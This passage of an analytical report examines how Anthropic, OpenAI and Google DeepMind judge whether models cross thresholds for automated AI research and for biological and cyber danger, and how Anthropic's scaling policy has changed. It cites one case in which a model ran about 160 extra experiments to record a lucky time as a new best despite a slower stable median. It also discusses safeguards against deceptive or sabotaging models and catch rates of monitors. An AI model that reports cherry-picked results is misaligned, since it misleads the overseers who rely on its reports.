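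Outsiders cannot tell whether Opus 5 would have crossed the old threshold. Anthropic writes that the model is not close to substituting for its researchers and engineers, "especially relatively senior ones", but a model could fall well short of a senior researcher and still do everything an entry-level one does. The "not crossed" results from February and July are based on different standards, so a chart that plotted them as the same result would wrongly suggest that the standard had not changed.

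### The capability index

The new threshold concerns the pace of progress, so Anthropic needed a way to measure that pace. A single benchmark would not work, because models soon reach the top score. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic introduced an index that combines hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, into one number for each model. Anthropic adapted the index from one by the research group Epoch AI and used about 300 models in the calculation.

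The index uses item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. It estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark on the same scale. In a common version, the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Because the difficulties are estimated too, a model doesn't need to take every test. It does need some tests near its own level, and Mythos Preview had few, since most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. That left its score uncertain.

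To look for acceleration, Anthropic plotted the index against time for the models that had set a new high. It fitted one straight line before a breakpoint date and another after it. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one, so a ratio of 2 means the index rose twice as fast after the breakpoint as before it. Anthropic tried three breakpoints, at the three models before the latest release, and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

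One unusually strong model can produce a range that wide. Suppose the index had been rising by one point a month and a new model lands four points above the old line. A line drawn to it from a breakpoint T months earlier rises by 1 + 4/T points a month. The same data therefore give a ratio of 2 if the breakpoint is four months back, 3 if two months back, and 5 if one month back. The ratio can show that Mythos Preview was above the trend, but with so few models it can't show how much the trend itself had steepened.

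Anthropic planned to use the index as another rule-out test. If overall progress had not sped up, AI could not be doubling its pace. Mythos Preview did not pass that test, because progress had sped up and most of the range was above 2. Anthropic then had to explain why AI was not the cause. Anthropic had introduced the index in the same card, so it had not said in advance what ratio would count or what explanation it would accept.

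### Four reasons for not blaming AI

Anthropic gives four reasons for its conclusion. The most direct is that people made the advances behind the jump. In interviews with Anthropic, those involved confirmed that they had no significant help from the AI models of the time. This is like a drug laboratory tracing a failed test to an analyst's error, and it would settle the matter if others could check it. Anthropic says this is the reason it is least able to support in public, because the research is sensitive, though it gave outside reviewers more detail. The interviews also rely on researchers' own accounts of how much credit they deserve.

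Anthropic's second argument, made in April, is about timing. The jump up to Mythos Preview reflects the work that went into building it, so any AI contribution came from an earlier model. Mythos Preview's own effect would show only in later models. This is correct, but it means that the index can't show whether a new model speeds up AI research. In July, Anthropic nevertheless cited the lack of further acceleration in the index as evidence about Opus 5. Under the April argument, that result is better evidence about whether Mythos Preview sped up the work on its successors.

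The third reason is that a gain in researchers' productivity speeds up progress by a smaller factor, because ideas still have to be tested at scale and computing power is scarce. Staff estimate that they are about four times as productive with Mythos Preview as they would be with no AI. Anthropic estimates that this speeds up overall progress by less than a factor of two, and that doubling the speed of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.

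If progress grows as productivity raised to some power e, those figures imply that e is roughly 0.19, because doubling progress takes a 40-fold gain in productivity (40^e = 2). A fourfold gain then speeds up progress by 4^0.19, or about 1.3 times. If e were 0.5, the same gain would double progress and put the model at the threshold. Anthropic doesn't publish its estimate of e or the evidence for it, although the verdict depends more on e than on the survey.

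Anthropic followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. Each contribution was real but smaller than it first seemed or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. This evidence is useful, but Anthropic points out that it had checked mostly positive claims. Nobody seems to have looked as hard for contributions that people had overlooked. The follow-up to the first staff survey was skewed in the same direction.

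A test by outside evaluators gives some support to Anthropic's view. They gave Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem whose solution depended on five key insights. Opus 4.6 found two and Mythos Preview found four, which the evaluators thought would take an experienced engineer several days to a week. But Mythos Preview judged its own ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. The evaluators also cautioned that the problem may have suited AI unusually well, because it gave quick and clear feedback, and that the model had too little time to run many experiments.

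### Refitting the index at each release

When Anthropic adds new models and benchmarks to the index, it recalculates every score, including those of old models. It warns that the new values do not exactly match the ones it published before, but says the changes are well within the margins of error. Anyone who combined scores from different system cards into one series would therefore be mixing several versions of the index.

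A refit can also change the apparent size of past jumps. If Anthropic adds hard benchmarks on which its newest model does especially well, the measured gap between that model and its predecessor grows, although neither model has changed. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty. It also refit the index for each past release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. Publishing the score each model received at release beside its latest score would let outsiders run the same check.

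The refitted index in the July card scored Mythos 5 at 161.3 and Opus 5 at 162.1, with a 95% interval of 158.0 to 167.3 for Opus 5. The scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130, so the best score had risen by about 16 points a year. At that rate, an interval 9 points wide covers about seven months of average progress, so the index is of little use for comparing two models released six weeks apart.

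Anthropic's handling of Opus 5 also shows that a seemingly mechanical calculation can depend on judgement. In April, Anthropic's rule was to leave out models that did not advance the frontier. Opus 5 had the highest score so far, but Anthropic treated it as a non-frontier model and left the slope ratios unchanged, presumably because its lead over Mythos 5 was too small to be meaningful. This choice probably didn't make the company look better, because including Opus 5 would most likely have lowered the ratio. Opus 5 gained only 0.8 points in six weeks, slower than the average pace.

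The baseline Anthropic uses for comparison matters more. In July, Anthropic still compared new models with the trend from before Mythos Preview, and Opus 5 was above it. In the September card, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1's ability to accelerate research as "in line with current trends". If those trends include the steeper period since April, Anthropic now treats as normal a pace that prompted a four-part explanation for Mythos Preview. This would be the same problem as updating the expected death rate on a surgical chart after a bad year.

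### Judgement from daily use

Anthropic reached its verdict on Mythos Preview mainly because the model, which it had used extensively in its own work, did not seem close to being able to replace its researchers. Anthropic describes this as a qualitative judgement, separate from these measurements, by its Responsible Scaling Officer, who drew on conversations with employees and on watching how research was going. It admits that the basis for such a judgement is hard to show to outsiders, because the model does so well on any task defined clearly enough to be a test.

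Anthropic published three examples of failures. In the first, the model wrote a tutorial in which the user found four factual errors, even though the user had asked twice for fact-checking. In the second, it gave two confident but contradictory explanations of how Anthropic's own software behaves, and a quick test then proved the second explanation wrong. In the third, after finishing an optimisation task, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code to get a lucky measurement. It recorded a time of 7.473 microseconds as a new best while noting that the stable median was about 7.58.

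These examples show real weaknesses, but Anthropic chose them from internal reports of problems, so they don't show how often the model fails or how it compares with a person. Entry-level researchers also make factual errors and sometimes pick their luckiest result. The examples might be more useful as anchor cases, which the officer would judge again a year later without knowing which model produced them.

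For Opus 5, Anthropic again put daily use first, and added that its internal measures showed no "sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of its progress. It publishes only some of those measures, for competitive reasons. A burst of AI-driven progress might not count as "sustained" until it had lasted for some time, and Anthropic does not say how long. Opus 5 also had to show no sudden increase in use by staff, which Anthropic would have expected from a large practical advance on Mythos 5. This is a reasonable indirect check, but it would work less well if staff were already using an almost equally capable model for everything they could.

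Daily use covers the vague, slow and messy parts of research that short tests like the old tasks cannot capture, and the people judging the model know the work well. But this kind of evidence is also the most exposed to acceptance drift, because those people use each new model for weeks before they judge it and may come to see its abilities as ordinary. They also work for the company that wants to release it. The cards don't show that their standards drifted, but they include no measurement that would detect it.

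The gap between what the tests can measure and what the verdict depends on has kept widening. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Anthropic's November models translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check in 30 hours. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 before its release and considered it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development. METR's opinion is a useful second judgement but not a fully separate one, because it relied partly on a questionnaire and an interview with Anthropic, which could also review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

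Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews each of these cards on his blog, was less accepting. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) titled his section on the automated-research threshold "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". Readers could no longer settle the disagreement by comparing a score with a limit.

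## Biological and cyber danger levels at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

For automated research, Anthropic kept finding reasons to conclude that its models had not crossed the threshold. With biological and cyber risks, developers have more often added safeguards before they were sure a model needed them. This makes the acceptance rule stricter, because developers treat an inconclusive result like a bad one. But if a company repeats the same precaution at every release, it may stop looking closely at each new model.

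### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A High capability significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A Critical capability creates a new kind of route to such harm, and a model that has one needs safeguards during development as well as before release.

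OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold" that it chose in advance. The Safety Advisory Group then reviews the scores and applies "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". If the scores are below the thresholds, the group may conclude that the model has not reached the danger level. If they are above, it can declare the level reached or ask for deeper research, such as red teaming by experts.

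The previous version of OpenAI's framework had four levels. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI used to rule out releasing any model above "medium risk" but would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable protections. The change is smaller than this suggests, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, while the new levels describe what a model can do without them.

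Other changes did loosen the rule. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework. It also allowed itself to reduce its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do that, it must judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels because it had not used them in practice. Those levels could still have helped outsiders see a model approaching High. "Below High" now covers both a model with no relevant ability and one just below the threshold.

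The table lists the main decisions that followed.

| Date | Model | OpenAI's decision | Stated grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | First High rating in biology | Precaution, after several small gains |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 Thinking | High in biology | Same treatment as ChatGPT agent |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High in biology, first High rating in cyber | Passed all three cyber tests, so High could not be ruled out |
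| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Safeguards for High cyber ability | Same approach as for GPT-5.3-Codex |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | High in biology, first Critical rating in cyber | Above the limit on three of four biology tests; expert cyber assessments |

### The first High rating in biology

In June 2025, OpenAI warned that its biological assessments relied on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon. A month later it released ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated the model as High anyway.

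A reader would not have expected this from most of the published scores. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on a virology test. It had the best score on ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, but scored below the median expert's 42%. On a third test, it scored between the two expert baselines of 63% and 80%, as did every other model tested.

SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, found a clearer difference. It gave ChatGPT agent ten questions that needed extensive searches of the scientific literature. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 had averaged 1.5. On two of SecureBio's other tests, ChatGPT agent scored below o3, but the product seemed to have changed during testing and had begun answering after one short step of reasoning.

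OpenAI based its decision on the accumulation of small changes. "Considered in isolation, each recent increase in capability may appear minor," it wrote, but together such increases could take a model over the threshold. A CUSUM chart works on the same principle, signaling when a running total of small deviations passes a set limit. OpenAI published neither a running total nor a limit, so an outsider could not have worked out from the numbers why this release was the first to be rated High.

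### The biology tests after 2025

OpenAI treated GPT-5 Thinking as High in August 2025 and continued to do so with later models. Comparing their scores is difficult because the expert baselines changed. In July 2025, OpenAI reported a human average of 40% on 350 virology questions. In February 2026, it reported a median expert score of 22.1% on a set of the same size from the same supplier. The scoring method may have changed, but OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. A chart of each model's lead over the experts would have jumped by about 18 points even if the models' scores had stayed the same.

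Cleaning up a test can also change the result. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that o3 scored 43% on ProtocolQA, just above the median expert. It later removed more cases in which the model could have found the answers online, and o3 fell below the median.

By September 2026, OpenAI was publishing both the scores and the limits. The table shows the four tests for the High level from its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

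| Test | Limit | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as successes because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. This choice is cautious, and it decided the result of the third test. But it also makes a model trained to refuse more often appear more capable. OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in the reported scores to safety training. Anyone who charts these results should plot both columns, along with the share of questions refused.

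The limits also depend on which expert score OpenAI uses for comparison. For three of the tests, the limit is roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. For the tacit knowledge test, it is the score of the experts' most common answer to each question, which is harder to beat. The 80th-percentile expert scored 63% on that test, and every model OpenAI tested in July 2025 scored higher.

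With refusals counted as successes, Astra exceeded three of the four limits, and OpenAI decided to keep its High rating as a precaution. An outsider can follow most of this reasoning, but OpenAI does not say how many tests a model must pass to be rated High. OpenAI is also considering retiring the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench because they may be saturated. If it had already done so, Astra would have passed one of the two remaining tests, and the case for High would have looked weaker for the same model. OpenAI adds that laboratory studies with real participants could eventually change its conclusion, but does not say what result would be enough.

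For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI retired two of its three tests and added three new ones. Astra stayed below the limit on all four current tests. On the one test OpenAI kept, Astra scored 0.528 against a limit of 0.600, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The retirements do not seem to have helped the company, since Astra scored zero on one of the retired tests. On that test, OpenAI had found that some unfinished versions of the model could infer a useful clue from a variable's name.

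The limits on the new tests are less certain. OpenAI calls them preliminary and says setting them was difficult. It drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, but does not say whether it set the limits before seeing Astra's scores.

### High cyber ability in GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first model OpenAI rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI writes in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it could not be certain the model had reached the threshold. However, the model was the first to pass all three tests that OpenAI uses as warning signs. OpenAI regards passing all three as necessary but not sufficient for High, so it could have asked for more evidence and rated the model below High.

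The three tests cover finding flaws, attacking consistently, and carrying out a whole operation in a simulated network. OpenAI wrote that the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, was not consistent enough for High. Yet on the test OpenAI associates with consistency, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and the new model scored 90%. OpenAI ran each of the 34 challenges three times, so the difference is about three successes in 102 attempts and could easily be due to chance.

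The improvement was larger on the simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 9 for the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But four of the scenarios were new, and on the other eleven, GPT-5.3-Codex solved ten and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max nine. OpenAI had good reason to add harder scenarios, but two of the new ones account for most of the apparent gain over GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

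Irregular, an outside security company, found no clear advance from GPT-5.2 Thinking to GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.2 Thinking matched or beat GPT-5.3-Codex on all three groups of Irregular's challenges, although the two models used different supporting software. GPT-5.3-Codex also solved none of the scenarios in a separate test of long, multi-stage operations. OpenAI could have cited these results as reasons to stay below High, but it chose the stricter rating.

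An outsider could not have reconstructed the decision, because OpenAI says the model passed "all thresholds" but does not state the three pass marks in its discussion. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published a month later, describes the first time the company extended its safeguards for High cyber ability to a general-purpose model.

### What the High rating required

The new rating led to a dispute over OpenAI's obligations. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused the company of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. These safeguards were meant to protect against misalignment, where a model deceives people or sabotages their work without being asked to. The group argued that the release broke California's SB 53, which requires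 large developers to follow their published frameworks.

OpenAI denied this. It said the safeguards were needed only when a model had both High cyber ability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work for extended periods without supervision. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy, based on indirect tests and its experts' judgement. In a note in the system card, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it.

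The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that a company should clarify an unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and said the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

The framework gives OpenAI's reading some support. In the table entry for High cyber ability, the column that describes the risk uses the phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. But the column of required safeguards lists protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" without mentioning autonomy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post from April 2025, described cyber as the only category that "triggers safeguards against misalignment". The post appeared ten months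 before the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, so it was not written to support either side.

Another part of the framework is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's position. It lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI can use to show that a model is protected against misalignment. The company would normally make such a claim in a safeguards report for the Safety Advisory Group to assess, but on OpenAI's reading, the same claim removes the need for the report.

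OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy, and that its monitoring of internal use would not have been adequate for a safeguards report because it checked the model's actions only afterwards. A report would therefore have depended heavily on the model's long-range autonomy, which OpenAI could not measure well.

OpenAI resolved an unclear rule in its own favour the first time the rule applied to one of its models. This does not prove acceptance drift, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company would have interpreted the rule in 2025. For the same release, OpenAI was strict about whether the model had reached the level but lenient about what the level required, so someone tracking its decisions would need to record the two separately.

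California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, according to Nolan. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal duties and wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

### Astra and the Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model still in development. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. A model can meet this threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help.

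OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives more direct evidence than a quiz score. Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known software flaws. Because the model might have seen some of the answers, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent flaws, and Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts then had Astra examine a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in both.

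One browser and one operating system are not "many" systems, so OpenAI again seems to have chosen the stricter reading. The decision led the company to delay parts of Astra's development and release. Outsiders can see how the evidence relates to the definition, but they cannot repeat the expert assessments or work out the decision from a score.

It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its framework's requirement to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. In August it paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements and let other work continue. OpenAI did not say in either announcement when it had specified a Critical standard, so outsiders cannot tell whether the remaining work complied. In 2025 it also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but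 it did not cite an updated version in either announcement.

### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines them as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. The company runs early-warning tests with alert thresholds that a model should reach before the critical level. If a model reaches the critical level, Google reviews a safety case before releasing the model.

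In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google concluded that the model was still below the critical level, but planned to test more often and sped up its work on safeguards. Later that year, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

An early alert gives a company time to prepare, so it is under less pressure to argue that a model is just below the real threshold. But if several models in a row reach the alert and Google releases them all, reaching the alert may come to seem normal, as O-ring erosion did at NASA. Google could guard against this by recording at each alert how far the model was from the critical level and what had changed since the previous alert.

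In April 2026, Google added "tracked capability levels" in some areas to catch less extreme risks sooner. OpenAI, by contrast, had dropped its two lower levels a year earlier. Flynn and colleagues also write that Google now explicitly decides whether a risk is acceptable. Records of such decisions would reveal acceptance drift, but Flynn and colleagues define the levels in words and give no scores or alert limits, so an outsider could not reconstruct a decision from their account.

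### Anthropic's precaution and its uplift trials

Anthropic made its first precautionary decision of this kind in May 2025, two months before OpenAI. It activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections when it released Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had reached the biological threshold for them, though it had not established that the model had done so.

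The next threshold up concerned help for more capable groups, such as moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Anthropic relied mainly on an uplift trial to rule out that Claude Opus 4.5 had crossed it in late 2025. In such a trial, some people attempt a planning task with the model's help and others without it. The result was extremely close to Anthropic's limit, but Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

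A result just below a limit is weak evidence that the model is really below it. Suppose a company will accept a model if it improves people's scores by less than a factor of two. Ten people working without the model average 30%, and ten people with it average 58%, a factor of 1.93. If scores within each group typically vary by 15 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3 to 2.6. The company could say that the model was below the limit, but an equally careful repeat of the trial could easily put it above.

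Another weakness of a written task is that producing a good plan is different from carrying it out in a laboratory. The trial could therefore overstate the danger, or it could understate it if a model is most useful when an experiment has gone wrong. To defend a close result, a company would need to publish the number of participants, the margin of error and the reasons for the limit.

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training produce known weapons, and the second if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model has crossed the first threshold, so it treats its stronger models as if they had. Outsiders therefore have no calculation to reconstruct for that threshold.

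For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic ran two uplift trials and had experts red-team the model. Anthropic concluded that the catastrophic risk from new kinds of weapons would remain low even if it made the model generally available, but "with substantial uncertainty".

### Automated tests for Claude Opus 5

Three months later, Anthropic used only automated tests to evaluate Claude Opus 5 for biological risks, without expert red teaming or uplift trials. Anthropic says it did this because the model did not go beyond what Claude Mythos 5 could do.

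Anthropic compares the scores with "benchmarks of notable capability". Reaching a benchmark does not automatically lead to any safeguard or further test. Opus 5 reached most of them. On the two long virology tasks, it scored 0.802 and 0.872, both above the benchmark of 0.80. On a sequence-design task that 57 human specialists also attempted, it scored above the specialists' 75th percentile. It did not reach the benchmark on a test of evading safety screening, where it succeeded for 7 of 10 targets and the benchmark was all 10.

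On these tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic still concluded that Mythos 5 was the stronger model in biology, partly because of a small experiment. Each model had 24 hours and a budget of $10,000 to plan a protein-design project and deliver 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Opus 5 attempted the project twice, delivering 17 designs the first time and none the second, and kept getting stuck checking its own work.

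This evidence is useful because short tests can miss this kind of failure. But it comes from three runs, and the two by Opus 5 used an early snapshot of the model. If that snapshot was weaker than the released version, the results would make the released version look safer than it is. On the automated tests, Anthropic had taken the more cautious approach of reporting the highest score from any snapshot. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not repeated the experiment at scale.

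The justification is also partly circular. Anthropic skipped the more demanding tests because it judged Opus 5 to be no more dangerous than Mythos 5, but those tests could have shown whether that was true. Comparing each model only with the last one can also miss small increases that add up, a weakness OpenAI described in 2025. Anthropic could reduce this problem by comparing each new model with one fixed older model that had been through full trials.

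Anthropic determined that Opus 5 had not crossed the second threshold. An outsider could not reach that conclusion from the published scores, which show Opus 5 above most of the marks and level with Mythos 5.

### When precaution becomes routine

The first precautionary rating usually brings new safeguards, while later ones mostly keep existing safeguards. This affects how much a company can learn from testing. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI listed seven kinds of biological evidence, including outside testing and sessions with experts. Seven months later, for GPT-5.3-Codex, it listed four sets of questions and kept the High rating. Testing less was reasonable because a worse score at that level would not have changed the safeguards.

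Anthropic says that once the necessary protections are in place, it considers it "less consequential" to determine exactly whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that it may discuss the question in less detail. This saves effort but removes the measurements that would show how quickly models are approaching the next threshold. OpenAI partly avoided this problem with Astra by adding new tests for the Critical level in biology. Anthropic also ran automated tests for its higher threshold but dropped the trials with people.

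The precautionary label can also stay the same while the level of protection changes. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts, while the best models refused more than 90% by combining training with other safeguards.

Companies do not always publish what they require of a safeguard. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI required the first stage of its cyber monitoring to catch at least 90% of conversations about cybersecurity. The second stage, which identifies the dangerous ones, caught 77.8% of the risky user prompts and 88.8% of the risky answers in a deliberately difficult set of examples. OpenAI gives no minimum for this stage, so if a later model's monitor caught only 70% and OpenAI still judged the risk "sufficiently minimized", outsiders could not tell whether the company had broken a rule.

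## Changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since. Outsiders cannot watch the company apply the policy, but they can compare versions to see whether the written rule has become stricter or looser. Anthropic (2026) listed version 3.4, from July, as current on 2 December 2026.

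### Coding the changes

The tables below code each change as looser, stricter, mixed or neutral. A change is looser if a company that broke the old rule could satisfy the new one, and stricter if a company that satisfied the old rule could break the new one. It is mixed if both are true and neutral if neither is. The codes apply only to the wording, so a looser change may still be wise. Most of the reasons come from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and most of those for version 3.0 come from Anthropic's post announcing it.

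The first table covers thresholds, tests and safeguards.

| Version | What Anthropic changed | Code | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, Oct 2024 | Extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six | Looser | Deadlines crowded out better tests |
| 2.0 | Stopped requiring stronger safeguards automatically for models that can copy and maintain themselves | Looser | Early forms of this ability do not need them |
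| 2.0 | Added a threshold for automated AI research | Stricter | Progress could outpace risk assessment |
| 2.0 | Replaced preset tests with a written case that the model is far from a threshold | Mixed | Preset tests can miss risks or be too cautious |
| 2.0 | Dropped a sixfold safety buffer and other fixed testing methods | Looser | Methods date quickly, and nobody can yet predict the right buffer |
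| 2.0 | Replaced detailed ASL-3 controls with broader goals | Mixed | Safeguards can adapt |
| 2.0 | Dropped protection against distillation (training a copy on a model's answers) from the lower security standard | Looser | Models at that level were not yet dangerous |
| 2.0 | Allowed lighter safeguards for internal and trusted users | Looser | Safeguards should fit the setting |
| 2.0 | Widened the exception for reckless rivals | Looser | Anthropic would add little to the total risk |
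| 2.1, Mar 2025 | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Stricter | Clarifies when ASL-3 is not enough |
| 2.1 | Split the automated-research threshold in two | Neutral | Adds detail on safeguards |
| 2.1 | Dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Looser | Thresholds do not come in neat levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded all sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard | Looser | Few employees could steal a model, so they add little risk |
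| 3.0, Feb 2026 | Removed the implied promise to pause | Looser | The least careful developers could end up setting the pace |
| 3.0 | Moved security against state attackers into recommendations for the industry | Looser | Very hard for one company to achieve alone |
| 3.0 | Raised the automated-research threshold | Looser | None in the announcement |
| 3.0 | Dropped radiological and nuclear weapons | Looser | None |
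| 3.0 | Added sabotage by AI systems | Stricter | AI companies use their own models extensively |
| 3.0 | Promised to match rivals' safeguards in some cases | Stricter | Helps avoid a race to the bottom |
| 3.1, Apr 2026 | Reworded the automated-research threshold | Mixed | Readers found it unclear |
| 3.1 | Stated that it may still choose to pause | Neutral | Readers found this unclear too |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Rewrote the threshold for new kinds of weapons | Mixed | Better fit to the threat |
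| 3.4, Jul 2026 | Raised the automated-research threshold again | Looser | The threshold is meant to capture runaway progress |

The second table covers reporting and oversight. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an independent body that helps oversee the company.

| Version | What Anthropic changed | Code | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Added capability and safeguards reports, expert input and wider duties for the Responsible Scaling Officer | Stricter | Decision-makers get a fuller picture |
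| 3.0 | Required a risk report every three to six months | Stricter | Extends a useful report from 2025 |
| 3.0 | Required a public roadmap of safety goals | Stricter | Achievable goals keep up the pressure |
| 3.0 | Required outside review of some risk reports | Stricter | Opens the company's reasoning to scrutiny |
| 3.2, Apr 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stricter | None |
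| 3.4 | Guaranteed unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff | Looser | Some details are too sensitive as the company grows |
| 3.4 | Let risk reports leave out up to the last 30 days | Looser | Makes thorough reports easier |
| 3.4 | Required public notice of every redaction | Stricter | Anthropic already did this |
| 3.4 | Clarified that several reviewers may divide up a report | Neutral | Every part still gets a reviewer |

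Overall, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised more disclosure but less action in 2026 than in 2023. Anthropic loosened its thresholds, tests and safeguards 13 times and tightened them 4 times. It tightened reporting and oversight 6 times and loosened them twice.

These counts depend on how finely someone divides the changes, and they give the pause commitment the same weight as a 30-day gap in reporting. Some codes are also open to dispute. In the comments on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (October 2024), one reader found the new ASL-3 security goals vaguer than the old controls, while another found them more precise about which attackers Anthropic had to stop. Someone could also treat the research threshold in version 2.0 as a replacement for the lower threshold for self-copying models, and count the two changes as a single loosening.

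Anthropic has made the new-weapons threshold easier to cross in one respect and harder in another. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a model crossed the threshold by giving significant help with weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Now the weapon need only be comparable to COVID-19, but the model must be able to replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

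The July change to the automated-research threshold is easier to code. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI tools, but the tools prevented the slowdown. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), Anthropic could have counted this as a doubling caused by AI. It no longer can, because progress must now also be twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much. Anthropic argues that progress in such a case might continue without speeding up. That is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect runaway progress, but a company could now depend on AI for half its progress without crossing it.

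### The pause commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public pledge "not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards did not keep up with the risk.

The policy has always allowed exceptions to its restrictions. In version 1.0, Anthropic could loosen them only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In version 2.0, it could lower its safeguards if any rival was about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection and posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic put this much wider exception in a footnote and left it out of the changelog.

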